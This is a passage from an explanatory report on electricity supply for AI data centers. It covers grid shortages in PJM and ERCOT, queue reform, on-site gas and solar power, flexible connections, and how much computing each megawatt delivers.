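The evidence for a shortage of power plants is clearest in PJM, the grid operator for parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia, including Northern Virginia, which has the world's best-known cluster of data centers. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which power plants sell a commitment to be available when demand is high. Electricity suppliers pay for these commitments and pass the cost on to their customers. Suppliers paid $14.7 billion for 2025, up from $2.2 billion the year before, and later in 2025 PJM could not buy enough capacity to cover its projected demand.

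*AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers expected to open in 2027 and 2028. High prices have attracted few new plants. The July 2026 auction, for the year that starts in mid-2028, drew only about 525 MW of new resources, while PJM's demand forecast for that year had risen by about 2 GW.

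New gas turbines take five to seven years to arrive, so a developer who ordered one after seeing the July price would miss the 2028 deadline by years. Investors may also stop building while demand is still growing, according to Crosier and colleagues, because each new plant lowers the price that all plants earn, including the others its owner already runs. In their simplified model of Texas, wholesale prices double from $30 to $60 per MWh over ten years if no new supply is added. That is an extreme case, since Texas added about 23 GW of generation between 2024 and 2025.

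A utility can still connect a data center during a capacity shortfall, but the shortfall raises bills for everyone on the grid and makes blackouts more likely. The head of Exelon, a large US utility company, has warned of rolling blackouts as early as 2027 in the regions where supply is tightest. Full power lines also raise bills, and they can keep a data center from connecting at all.

The equipment shortage makes the other two problems worse, because new lines and new plants need the same transformers and circuit breakers (which cut the current when something fails) as data centers. In 2025, US buyers typically waited two to three years for a large power transformer, and roughly as long for high-voltage breakers. A developer that orders early can wait for equipment while the grid study is under way. According to Mondaq, the March draft of ERCOT's rules counted equipment orders as one sign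 that a project was mature. A developer that orders early risks being left with equipment it can't use if the project fails the study, but a large company with many sites can usually move a transformer to another one. The equipment wait therefore hurts small developers most, along with utilities, which can't order parts for an upgrade until they know which upgrade they will build.

### Europe and China

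Waits are even longer in Europe's established data center hubs, where Wu and colleagues report that connecting to the grid can take up to ten years. Connections take this long because the lines are full and relieving them requires a lot of new construction, so extra power plants would do little to shorten the wait.

In China, state-owned companies run the grid and plan lines and power plants together. The country added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, over four times the highest demand ever recorded in Texas. Most of that was wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their rated output, and much of it is in the north and west, far from the coastal cities. Even so, a Chinese data center is much less likely to have to wait for a new power plant.

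### Texas has 474 GW of requests

In October 2025, data centers seeking to connect to ERCOT's grid had asked for 143.5 GW, when the record for demand on that grid was about 86 GW. The queue has grown enormously since. These counts include all large loads, most of them data centers:

| Date | ERCOT's large-load queue (GW) |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 |
| November 2025 | 226 |
| June 2026 | 438 |
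| August 2026 | 474 |

The first two figures come from Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and the June figure is ERCOT's own. The August figure, the latest available, comes from the headline of Walton (2026), *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. In one surge early in 2026, 137 new requests arrived totaling about 140 GW, or roughly 1 GW each, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). The demand record has also risen, to just over 90 GW.

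Companies will not build most of these projects, about 90% of which are data centers. Building all of them as AI data centers would cost around $13 trillion, at Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. They would have about ten times the capacity of all the AI data centers in the world today combined.

Much of the excess comes from companies that apply at several sites and plan to build at whichever connects first. BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests* describes this as hedging. It makes sense for each company, because nobody can know how much spare capacity a location has until the study is done. Other applications come from speculators who have no customer and hope to sell their place in line. When the queue stood at 233 GW, companies requesting about 128 GW had not yet submitted any studies for ERCOT to review, and only about 7.5 GW had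 connected.

The extra requests slow down the real ones. Until 2026, transmission companies studied each project separately, making assumptions about which earlier projects would go ahead. If one of those projects dropped out or a new one appeared nearby, the study could be out of date before it was finished. Jeff Billo, an ERCOT vice president, called this a "study doom loop" (KEDT, *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads*, 2026).

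As a rough calculation, suppose a study assumes that three earlier requests will all be built. If each has a 72% chance of withdrawing, the historical rate in US queues, and withdrawals are independent, the chance that all three go ahead is 0.28³, or about 2%. The study will almost certainly need redoing. One 242 MW wind farm was already operating when a restudy raised its bill for grid upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million.

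Speculative requests also distort the forecasts that planners use to decide which lines to build. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 put demand at 368 GW in 2032, with more than 250 GW from large loads, and ERCOT said the forecast was wrong. Building lines for all that demand would leave other customers paying for unused equipment, but building too few would delay real projects.

ERCOT's sorting of Batch Zero is the best evidence so far of how many requests are serious. By September, ERCOT had provisionally placed 204 projects totaling 66.4 GW in its top category, called base load. Most of these had finished their studies under the old process, and some were already running. Another 158 projects totaling 127.9 GW were far enough along for ERCOT to study in this batch. ERCOT excluded 373 projects totaling 302.2 GW. The three groups add up to 496.5 GW, more than the whole August queue,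 so the two counts evidently use different methods, and each group's share of the queue is only approximate.

Even the base-load category is too large to treat as a forecast, since its 66.4 GW equals nearly three quarters of Texas's record demand. A project can also lose its place if it fails verification or doesn't fix faults in its technical data, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026).

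Approval also doesn't mean that a site is using its power. ERCOT's March 2026 update lists 9,042 MW of large loads with approval to energize and a monthly peak of 3,883 MW drawn. The update dates that peak to March 2025, so if the date is right, the gap between approved and used power in March 2026 was probably smaller.

Politics has also added a delay. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers in the queue on August 3. ERCOT halted the Batch Zero sorting the same day and restarted it later that month on a revised schedule. ERCOT's audit reports are due on December 10, and regulators will discuss them on December 17. By December 3, only six of the more than 400 projects in the audit had indicated they would let ERCOT publish their individual answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has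 pledged a moratorium on data centers, which could stop even projects that pass the audit.

### Replacing first come, first served

Most US queues were originally free or nearly free, and operators handled requests in order of arrival. Regulators chose this system in the early 2000s, when the grid had plenty of spare capacity and they worried that utilities would favor their own power plants. It no longer works well because an early place in line costs little and can be very valuable.

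One remedy is to make joining the queue more expensive. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires large loads to pay a $100,000 fee and disclose duplicate requests. The disclosure rule is probably more useful, since planners could see that five 1 GW requests came from one developer who wanted a single site. The fee is tiny compared with the cost of a data center that runs to tens of billions of dollars. BIC Magazine expected the law to shrink the queue, but the queue had doubled by August, when the state was still putting the law into effect.

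Batch Zero also changes how ERCOT studies projects. ERCOT will model all the eligible projects together, decide how many megawatts each can have, and then ask developers for financial security. It will publish the final transmission plan after the deadline for providing that security, so the plan should leave out projects whose developers did not commit money. Operators elsewhere already study power plants in groups, which reduces restudies because one withdrawal changes the overall result less. ERCOT says it is the first US grid operator to allocate capacity to large loads in batches. The old order of arrival still matters because many base-load projects keep the megawatts they received under the earlier process. Developers who missed the July deadline cannot apply for the next batch until summer 2027.

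Three other large operators, MISO, PJM and SPP, have proposed scoring power plant projects and fast-tracking those they consider the most viable or the most necessary. Works in Progress objects that no scoring system can capture what developers know about their own projects, such as whether the neighbors are likely to fight the permit. It proposes auctioning places in small groups of projects that would get faster studies throughout the year. Speculators without customers would have little reason to bid against developers with strong projects, who would have a lot to lose by waiting.

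The essay compares this to tradable fishing quotas, which ended a dangerous race to catch the whole season's fish in a few days. But the value of a place on the grid depends on who else connects nearby, whereas a fishing quota is worth much the same whoever holds the others. Two projects at the same substation may need an upgrade that neither would need alone. Bidders would have to guess who else would connect, and some would overpay or drop out after seeing their study results.

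Auctions also suit power plants better than data centers. A power plant's bid depends roughly on what its electricity is worth at that location. An AI company bids based on what it expects to earn from its chips, and because a year's delay on a gigawatt campus could cost it billions, it would easily outbid a battery factory that needs 115 MW. Some would call that efficient, while others would say access to a public network should not go to the highest bidder. The regulators' original worry could also return, because a utility that recovers its costs from customers could outbid an independent developer.

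States have so far written most of the rules for connecting loads, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission. In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads of more than 20 MW to the transmission grid, and asked for a decision by the end of April 2026. ERCOT is largely outside FERC's authority because its grid lies within Texas, so the state will keep writing its own rules.

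These reforms can get serious projects through the studies sooner and keep speculative ones from delaying them, but they don't add any wires. A campus at a full substation still has to wait for the utility to build, unless it can accept non-firm service or generate its own power.

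## Can a data center get power without waiting for full grid service?

Developers can start before full grid service is ready by building a power plant at the site or by accepting non-firm service, a grid connection that the utility may cut back in the busiest hours of the year. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centers are considering off-grid power, to start sooner or to be more reliable. An on-site plant can be running two or more years before a new grid connection is ready, but its electricity usually costs more, and a gas plant can draw opposition over air pollution. Non-firm service is cheap, but the operator has to promise to use less power when the utility asks, and cloud companies have rarely agreed to that.

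### Gas turbines and engines

The grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW initially to xAI's first Memphis data center. xAI brought in gas turbines with a capacity of 422 MW, enough for the whole site, which reached 278 MW of IT power in early 2025 (389 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4). xAI planned to switch to grid power once the utility had upgraded its lines and to keep the turbines for emergencies.

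Developers who want to do the same now have to wait for turbines. Waiting lists run four to seven years, depending on the model (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026, *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*). Smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines take 18 to 24 months (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026, *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*). Some of these are mobile, and a crew can have a 30 MW unit ready within a day of delivery, so nearly all of the wait is for the factory to deliver them. Rented turbines can arrive sooner, but Newkirk and colleagues expect data centers to use up the rental supply eventually.

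Gas engines, which work like very large truck engines, are an alternative. Each produces 5 to 18 MW, compared with 30 to 60 MW for a small turbine, and starts from cold in about five minutes instead of ten. Ghosh and colleagues suggest combining six 38 MW turbines with 20 engines to make a 340 MW plant, which is close to what the 360 MW example campus needs. They list turbines as more efficient, at 45 to 50% compared with 35 to 40% for engines, but they probably swapped the two figures, because engines of this size usually burn less gas per unit of electricity than small turbines.

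An off-grid plant must also handle sudden changes in demand. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Barrier to Bridge* that a large campus can change its demand by tens to hundreds of megawatts in a second, because the GPUs in a training job start, pause and save their work together. The six turbines in that 340 MW plant can change their output by at most about 34 MW a minute. Batteries respond in about a tenth of a second, so Ghosh and colleagues pair them with the turbines. Software that limits how quickly GPUs raise and lower their power use also helps.

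Ghosh and colleagues propose building in phases, because some equipment arrives much sooner than the rest:

| Equipment | Lead time (months) |
|---|---|
| Batteries | 9–15 |
| Small gas turbines | 18–24 |
| Main substation transformers | 36–52 |
| Grid connection | 48–60 |

The campus opens after about two years, powered by turbines and batteries. Crews install the main transformer in the third year, and the campus connects to the grid in the fourth or fifth. The owner then keeps some of the turbines as backup, much as xAI planned to do in Memphis.

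Staying off the grid permanently is harder, because the site has no outside power to draw on when a turbine fails. In Newkirk and colleagues' design for an off-grid gas plant, diesel generators can supply the full load even if one of them fails, and the site stores at least 72 hours of fuel. This backup equipment goes unused nearly all year.

Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit very little smog-forming pollution. Newkirk and colleagues suggest that fuel cells could supply power during the few hours a year when solar panels and batteries fall short, but they did not model the cost.

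### The lawsuit over xAI's turbines

A developer in a hurry may be tempted to run turbines before getting an air permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, alleged in an April lawsuit that xAI was running 27 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the permits that the federal Clean Air Act requires, according to IBTimes UK's *NAACP Slams Elon Musk's xAI Data Center As A 'Potential Death Sentence'*. The gas plant there powers Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis-area data center.

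Earthjustice, an environmental law group working with the NAACP on its lawsuit, estimates that the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with about 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The NAACP says the pollution reaches homes and schools in mostly Black neighborhoods that already have high rates of respiratory illness. It wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI complies with the law.

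xAI denies wrongdoing. It argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue and that its turbines are mobile and therefore exempt. A federal judge rejected the exemption argument and let the case go ahead, as Chen (2026), in *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution*, reported on November 1. The Justice Department has tried to end the suit. It asked to join the case as a plaintiff and have it dismissed, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*, and it filed a claim against the NAACP seeking a declaration that the government has the power to do so, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

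The judge has not decided whether xAI broke the law, but a developer can no longer safely assume that mobile turbines need no permit. xAI told the court that losing the turbines would force it to abruptly shut down operations at Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. A company that skips the permit can gain months at the start, but if it has little other power, it risks having to shut down the whole site once it is full of chips.

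### Solar panels, batteries and the cost of waiting

Solar panels with batteries need no fuel or turbines, but their electricity is expensive, because an off-grid site needs enough panels and batteries to get through its longest cloudy spell. Newkirk and colleagues asked whether a faster start could make up for the higher price. They compared four ways to power the same data center:

- solar panels and batteries that supply alternating current (AC), the kind the grid carries
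- solar panels and batteries that supply direct current (DC)
- an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup
- a grid connection

The study divided the continental United States into 4,317 hexagons and designed the cheapest version of every off-grid system for each hexagon. The data center has 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs that train AI models around the clock, and it needs a power system that can deliver about 131 MW. The off-grid systems must supply the full load in at least 99% of hours. The calculation covers 27 years, including construction, and discounts future costs and electricity at 7% a year.

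The direct-current (DC) system is cheaper than the alternating-current (AC) one because solar panels produce direct current, batteries store it and chips use it. An AC system converts the current to AC and back, losing energy at each step. About 90% of the panels' output reaches the computing hardware in the DC design, against 83% in the AC design. The DC design also needs no inverters, which convert DC to AC. It costs about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), 18% less than the AC design.

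Both solar designs need far more equipment than the data center's size suggests. For a 65 MW site in southern California, one of the sunniest parts of the country, the DC design has 447 MW of panels and 264 MW of four-hour batteries. The panels would cover about 1,900 acres, at the 4.17 acres per megawatt that Newkirk and colleagues assume. The 360 MW example campus would need about 10,000 acres, or 16 square miles. The worst run of cloudy days matters more than the average sunlight. Solar power costs $0.21 per kWh at a site in Colorado and $0.61 at a foggy one in northern California, though both get about the same sunlight in a year.

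On the cost of electricity alone, the grid usually wins. Newkirk and colleagues then add the value of the computing that the owner loses while waiting for power, which gives a speed-adjusted cost:

$$\text{speed-adjusted cost} = \frac{\text{construction} + \text{running costs} + \text{lost compute}}{\text{electricity delivered}}$$

$$\text{lost compute} = \text{GPUs} \times \text{hours of waiting} \times \text{rent per GPU-hour}$$

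They discount each year's amounts and use a rent of $2.40 per GPU-hour, from a May 2025 price index for the H100. They assume that solar takes two years to build and a gas plant four. For the grid they use a typical wait for each state, from 2.5 to 5 years. At their example site in southeastern Colorado, the adjustment reverses the order of gas and solar:

| Power system | Time to build | Cost per kWh | Speed-adjusted cost per kWh |
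|---|---|---|---|
| Gas with diesel backup | 4 years | $0.173 | $1.260 |
| AC solar with batteries | 2 years | $0.374 | $0.819 |
| DC solar with batteries | 2 years | $0.288 | $0.731 |

As a rough estimate, renting out 100,000 GPUs for a year at $2.40 an hour brings in about $2.1 billion. The servers use around 0.8 TWh a year, and DC solar costs 11.5 cents more per kWh than gas, so choosing solar adds about $92 million a year to the electricity cost, or $2.3 billion over 25 years. But solar lets the data center open two years earlier, which brings in $4.2 billion in rent.

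DC solar had the lowest speed-adjusted cost in 85% of locations across the country. The grid was cheapest by this measure in the other 15%, in places such as East Texas and Georgia, where industrial electricity is below 6 cents per kWh and the wait for grid service is about three years. Gas was cheapest almost nowhere. When Newkirk and colleagues assumed that a gas plant could be ready in three years instead of four, DC solar was cheapest in 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%. Gas did best in cloudy regions such as the upper Midwest, the Appalachians and the Pacific Northwest.

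### How far to trust the 85%

These percentages are shares of land area, so a desert hexagon in Nevada counts as much as one in Northern Virginia, where developers build far more data centers. The result also depends on several assumptions, some better supported than others.

The paper's figures imply that solar beats gas at the Colorado site as long as a GPU-hour is worth more than about $0.43, which is far below any likely rent. The comparison with the grid is much closer. In the median location, solar beats grid power only if a GPU-hour is worth more than $1.61.

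The rental price overstates what an owner loses by waiting for power, because the owner can also put off buying the chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, the servers in this example would cost about $3.2 billion. Over five years, that is roughly $0.73 per GPU-hour, which leaves $1.67 of the $2.40 rent. At $1.67, the grid would beat solar in nearly half of the country instead of 15%. Newkirk and colleagues argue that the rental price is too low for an AI lab, which may value its own training runs more highly than the market does.

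**Chips on hand.** Early power is useful only if there are chips to run on it. If the GPUs for the Colorado site arrived in year four, the solar plant would sit unused for two years, and gas would be cheaper. On the rough figures above, solar needs a head start of about 13 months with chips installed, or somewhat less after discounting, to cover its extra $2.3 billion. Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge this and advise companies to count lost compute from their own chip delivery dates.

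The model's weakest assumption is probably that every kind of turbine takes three years to deliver. Ghosh and colleagues give 18 to 24 months for small ones. In Newkirk and colleagues' own sensitivity test, the speed-adjusted cost of a gas plant at the Colorado site would fall to $0.65, below DC solar's $0.73, if the plant could be ready in two years. Small turbines burn more gas than the ones in that test, but gas power still costs only about $0.21 per kWh at a 24,000-GPU site that uses them. So a developer who can get small turbines and an air permit within two years should usually choose gas, while the case for solar is strongest for developers still on a waiting list.

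Building solar power for a data center would take an estimated two years. The estimate comes from an earlier study and interviews with industry experts, and it assumes that developers can get the land without delay. Nobody has run an all-DC system at this scale. Standards for it are unfinished, some of its safety equipment is not yet on the market, and most electricians know only AC. AC solar is a mature technology, though, and in the Colorado example it would also be ready sooner than a gas plant, which would take four years.

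Newkirk and colleagues had no national data on how long data centers wait to connect to the grid, so they used the waits for power plants. They also left out the cost of the grid upgrades that a large data center can trigger. Texas regulators' staff want data centers to pay for their own connection facilities. That requirement would make the grid less favorable in this comparison.

### Spare capacity on a grid built for its busiest hour

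A developer may be able to use the grid sooner, without building a power plant, by giving up a little of its supply. Utilities build for the hour of highest demand, which in Texas usually comes on a hot summer afternoon, so much of their equipment sits idle the rest of the year. Bashir and colleagues list a peak of 85.5 GW for ERCOT and an average of 54.4 GW, or 64% of the peak. In PJM the average is 59% of the peak. According to Works in Progress, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time in 2024.

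Suppose the lines to the 360 MW campus can carry its full load except during 100 hours a year, when they can carry only 270 MW. With firm service, the campus gets 270 MW until the utility builds another line. With non-firm service, it gets 360 MW now but has to cut its use by 90 MW during those 100 hours. The cuts add up to 9,000 MWh, or 0.3% of the electricity it would otherwise use in a year.

In 2025, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new load US grids could take on these terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* puts their estimate at roughly 100 GW if the new loads gave up 0.5% of their yearly electricity. The cuts would average a quarter of the load for two hours at a time and total fewer than 200 hours a year. This is consistent with the 0.5% figure, which equals about 44 hours a year at full power, or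 about 175 hours at a 25% cut.

A hundred gigawatts is more than twice the capacity of all AI data centers worldwide. But the Duke team compared each region's hourly demand with its past peaks, which shows whether the region has spare power plants but not whether the lines to a particular site have room, and full lines are the main problem in the United States. The spare capacity is also spread across the country. The Duke team estimated ERCOT's share at about 10 GW, while the projects that ERCOT provisionally placed in its top category in September total 66.4 GW.

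Wu and colleagues modeled the power lines by placing three data centers on a standard test network and calculating how much data center capacity it could host without new lines. They sorted computing work into three types: requests from users, which another data center can handle; batch jobs, which can wait; and work that can't be moved or delayed. In the model, the workload grows with the size of the data centers, and flexible jobs must still meet their deadlines.

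| Flexibility allowed | Hosting capacity compared with no flexibility |
|---|---|
| None | 4,635 MW |
| Moving requests between sites | +5% |
| Delaying batch jobs | +21% |
| Both | +34% (6,232 MW) |

Using both methods adds 362 MW more than the sum of their separate gains, because a job that can shift in both time and place is more likely to fit into an hour and a line with room. The result probably overstates what a real operator could do. The model schedules a whole year at once, using advance information about when the lines will be busy, and it coordinates all three data centers as if one company ran them. A developer with a single campus could only delay jobs, which gives a gain of 21% at best.

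### Slowing AI jobs in Phoenix

Calculations like these assume that a data center can cut its power on request without ruining its customers' work. A 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, tested this on a real cluster, using software that slowed jobs that could tolerate a delay when the grid was busy and left the others alone. The software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours and still met the service guarantees, according to a summary by Ghosh and colleagues. This cut was as large as the average one in the Duke estimate and lasted an hour longer. The method needed no batteries or new hardware.

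However, the trial used only 256 GPUs, which would draw less than 0.3 MW if they used as much power as H100s. A campus would have to do the same with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, many of them working on a single job. The people behind the trial also have a commercial interest in it. Varun Sivaram, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and co-authored the trial, runs Emerald AI, which develops this kind of software.

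### Compulsory cuts in Texas and PJM

Texas already requires some flexibility from loads of 75 MW or more under Senate Bill 6. Sites that connect after the end of 2025 need equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when ERCOT orders blackouts. In an emergency, ERCOT can tell large customers with enough backup generation to run it or use less power. The law also creates a paid program for large customers who volunteer to cut demand. It doesn't promise an earlier connection, the main benefit of non-firm service, in return.

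In January 2026, PJM's board proposed that new large loads either bring their own new power plants or accept cuts before other customers when supply is short. This approach suits PJM because it is mainly short of power plants, and cutting data centers' power for a few hours lowers the peak those plants have to cover. It helps less when a campus's local line is full on most days, because the campus would have to cut demand far more often.

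### Why operators may refuse

Brief power cuts seem worthwhile for a company that wants to open sooner. Losing 0.5% of a year's computing costs the 100,000-GPU data center about $10 million in rent, while waiting another year to open costs $2.1 billion, about 200 times as much.

Newkirk and colleagues' results also suggest that AI data centers don't need perfectly reliable power. Raising uptime from 90% to 99% is worth about $0.20 per kWh in computing, which they found justifies the cost in nearly every climate they tested. Raising it to 99.9% did not justify the cost in any of them. A site that is fully down for 1% of the year loses about 88 hours, twice the 44 full-power hours in the Duke estimate.

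Even so, operators have reasons to hesitate. Cloud companies promise customers nearly 100% uptime, and a company that rents out servers may be unable to slow them without breaking a contract. Data centers that answer users' requests run at 90 to 100% of capacity during business hours and about half of capacity between 1 and 5 a.m. On a hot weekday, the grid may need these data centers to cut power just when customers are using the most computing. GPUs in a training job work in step, so slowing some can slow the whole job.

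Cutting demand also loses a data center much more in rent than it saves on electricity. An eight-GPU server that rents for $19.20 an hour uses 7.3 kWh in that time, so the owner loses about $2,600 in rent for every MWh the server doesn't use. Texas wholesale power costs around $30 per MWh in Crosier and colleagues' model. Few operators will cut demand to save on their power bill, so the offer has to include an earlier connection.

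Operators also can't be sure how many hours of power cuts they are agreeing to. Each campus that accepts non-firm service on a line adds to the hours when the line is full. Cuts that start at 100 hours a year could grow to several hundred unless the contract limits them. Power plant developers face a similar choice and mostly wait for firm service. They request it for 87% of the capacity in US queues, according to Works in Progress, largely because plants with non-firm service can't earn payments for being available when demand peaks. Data centers don't receive those payments, so they have less reason to wait.

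A utility gains little from a risky connection and takes the blame for a blackout. Bashir and colleagues contrast utilities' regulated profits, which averaged a 9.7% return on equity in 2025 rate cases, with operating margins of around 40% at Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. Utilities also have reason to worry about data centers that cut demand too quickly. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused about 1.5 GW of data center load to drop off the grid within seconds, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation compared to suddenly losing a large nuclear plant. Some utilities therefore limit how quickly large customers can change their demand. At Southern Company's limit of 20 MW a minute, the 360 MW campus would need about four and a half minutes to shed a quarter of its load.

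Operators who don't want to slow their servers can cover the cuts with batteries. The 360 MW campus would need 180 MWh of batteries to replace a quarter of its supply for two hours. At the battery and equipment prices in Newkirk and colleagues' model, these would cost about $55 million, less than half a percent of the roughly $13 billion that a campus with 300 MW of IT power costs. The batteries would arrive in 9 to 15 months, well before a new line. Longer cuts, such as those in a heat wave that lasts into the evening, would need more batteries or the site's backup generators. Air permits typically limit these generators to between 200 and 500 hours a year, more than the roughly 175 hours of cuts in the Duke estimate.

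## How much computing does each megawatt deliver?

One data center can do several times as much computing as another with the same grid connection, depending on how much of the power reaches the AI chips and how much work the chips do per watt. Most of the recent improvement has come from more efficient chips, and its size depends on the kind of work measured.

### From the substation to the chips

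Suppose a data center full of Nvidia's GB200 chips takes one megawatt from its substation. Epoch AI used Nvidia's specifications to estimate how much of that power is left after each stage when the site runs at its peak:

| What uses the power | Power before the stage ÷ power after it | Power left (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 1.4 | 714 |
| Switches between servers, management computers | 1.14 | 627 |
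| Processors, storage and connections inside the servers | 1.53 | 410 |

The GPUs get the remaining 410 kW, which is where the 40% figure comes from. The cooling ratio is the least certain of the three because it averages two estimates, 1.35 and 1.44, and because water-cooled and air-cooled chillers can differ twofold in efficiency.

Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, gives a higher share, 50 to 60% of a hyperscale site's energy. The two figures are compatible, because with a PUE of 1.1 instead of 1.4, Epoch AI's other ratios would put the GPUs' share at 52%. Ritchie's figure also covers energy used over time, including cool nights when the chillers use little power.

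More efficient buildings can't add much more computing per megawatt. Cutting PUE from 1.4 to 1.1 gives servers 27% more power, but an operator can do that only once. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that the big AI labs started out in modern facilities, so future gains have to come from better chips, more efficient models and busier servers.

### The same sum with two generations of chips

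Newkirk and colleagues modeled a data center with 100,000 H100s and a power system that can deliver about 131 MW. Each H100 is rated at 700 W, so the chips account for 70 MW, or 53% of the total. That share is high because 131 MW leaves little for cooling when every server runs at full power. xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, also had 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 139 MW. At a PUE of 1.4, the facility would need 195 MW, and the chips would take 36% of it.

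The GB200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell family, which provided half of the peak arithmetic capacity of all AI chips sold by mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Each GB200 GPU does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100 and is rated at about 1.2 kW. With its share of the processors and networking, it needs about 2.1 kW of IT power (1.2 × 1.53 × 1.14). An H100 needs 1.39 kW, based on Colossus 1.

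A site with 131 MW of IT power can run about 94,000 H100s or about 63,000 GB200 GPUs. The GB200 site has a third fewer GPUs but about 1.7 times the computing, equal to nearly 160,000 H100s. Most of the gain comes from the chip, which does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per watt. The rest comes from the equipment around the chip, which uses less power for each watt that goes to a GPU.

Epoch AI's site records show a similar difference. The table combines Epoch's estimates of power and of computing capacity in H100-equivalents. The last two rows are plans.

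| Site and date | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion, August 2024 | Google's own (TPUs) | 237 | 80,000 | 340 |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | Nvidia H100 | 139 | 100,000 | 720 |
| Stargate Abilene, December 2025 | Nvidia GB200 | 211 | 250,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, March 2026 | Amazon Trainium2 | 910 | 690,000 | 760 |
| Meta Hyperion, January 2028 | Not yet known | 1,676 | 3,700,000 | 2,210 |
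| New Carlisle, March 2028 | Not yet known | 1,925 | 1,700,000 | 880 |

New Carlisle would have more power than Hyperion in 2028 but less than half the computing. Both figures depend on Epoch AI's assumptions about chips that the owners may not have ordered yet, so they could change a lot.

### How much of the growth comes from power

The computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, and the record for power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the two gives the growth in computing per megawatt:

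$$\frac{\text{growth in computing}}{\text{growth in power}} = \frac{3.3}{2.3} \approx 1.4 \text{ per year}$$

On a logarithmic scale, power accounts for about 70% of the growth in computing and efficiency for the other 30%. If sites had stopped adding power, the computing record would have grown 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

The factor of 1.4 matches Epoch AI's separate estimate, based on chip specifications, that AI hardware gets about 40% more energy-efficient each year. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), Epoch AI divided each chip's peak arithmetic rate by its rated power and found that the ratio for leading chips had doubled about every two years.

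The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI rarely knows how many chips a site holds, so it usually estimates computing by multiplying the site's power by the efficiency of the chips its owner mostly buys. Dividing that estimate by power largely gives back the assumed efficiency. The growth rates are also uncertain. When Epoch AI varied its site estimates at random within their margins of error, computing grew between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year and power between 1.5-fold and 2.9-fold. These ranges are too wide to tell whether efficiency rose 1.4-fold a year rather than 1.1-fold or 2-fold.

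In September 2024, Colossus 1 became the site with the most computing capacity, although it had 139 MW of power and Google's Papillion site, the largest by power, had 237 MW. Colossus 1 led because its chips did about twice as much arithmetic per megawatt as Papillion's.

OpenAI's growth implies a similar number. Epoch AI estimates that the company tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing grew about fourfold a year, which means computing per megawatt grew about 1.3-fold a year. Here too, the computing estimate relies partly on an assumption about hardware efficiency.

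Comparing two chips directly avoids the circularity and gives a lower figure. The H100 dates from 2022, and Blackwell had not yet arrived in October 2024, so the 1.7-fold gain took at least two years, which is no more than about 30% a year. That figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI uses to calculate H100-equivalents. The GB200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise, at twice the speed. If a model tolerates the lower precision, a GB200 working in 4 bits delivers more than three times as much computing per megawatt as an H100 working in 8 bits, a gain of up to about 80% a year. The 40% is a reasonable long-run average, but a particular upgrade can fall well above or below it.

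### Serving agents takes memory as well as arithmetic

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic. They suit the training of models fairly well, but they can mislead about inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Inference happens in two stages:

- **Reading the request.** The chips process all the input at once, so the work is mostly arithmetic. They store the results in memory as a cache, a set of working notes on the conversation.
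- **Writing the answer.** The model produces one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to load the model and the cached notes from memory again, so they spend much of their time waiting for data.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. At 4 bits each, the parameters fill 500 GB. The rack's memory can deliver 576 TB a second, so loading the whole model takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 loads. But the rack can serve many users from each load. For a batch of *B* users who each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, the time in milliseconds is roughly:

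$$t = \max(\underbrace{1.5B}_{\text{arithmetic}},\ \underbrace{869 + 0.5B}_{\text{moving data}})$$

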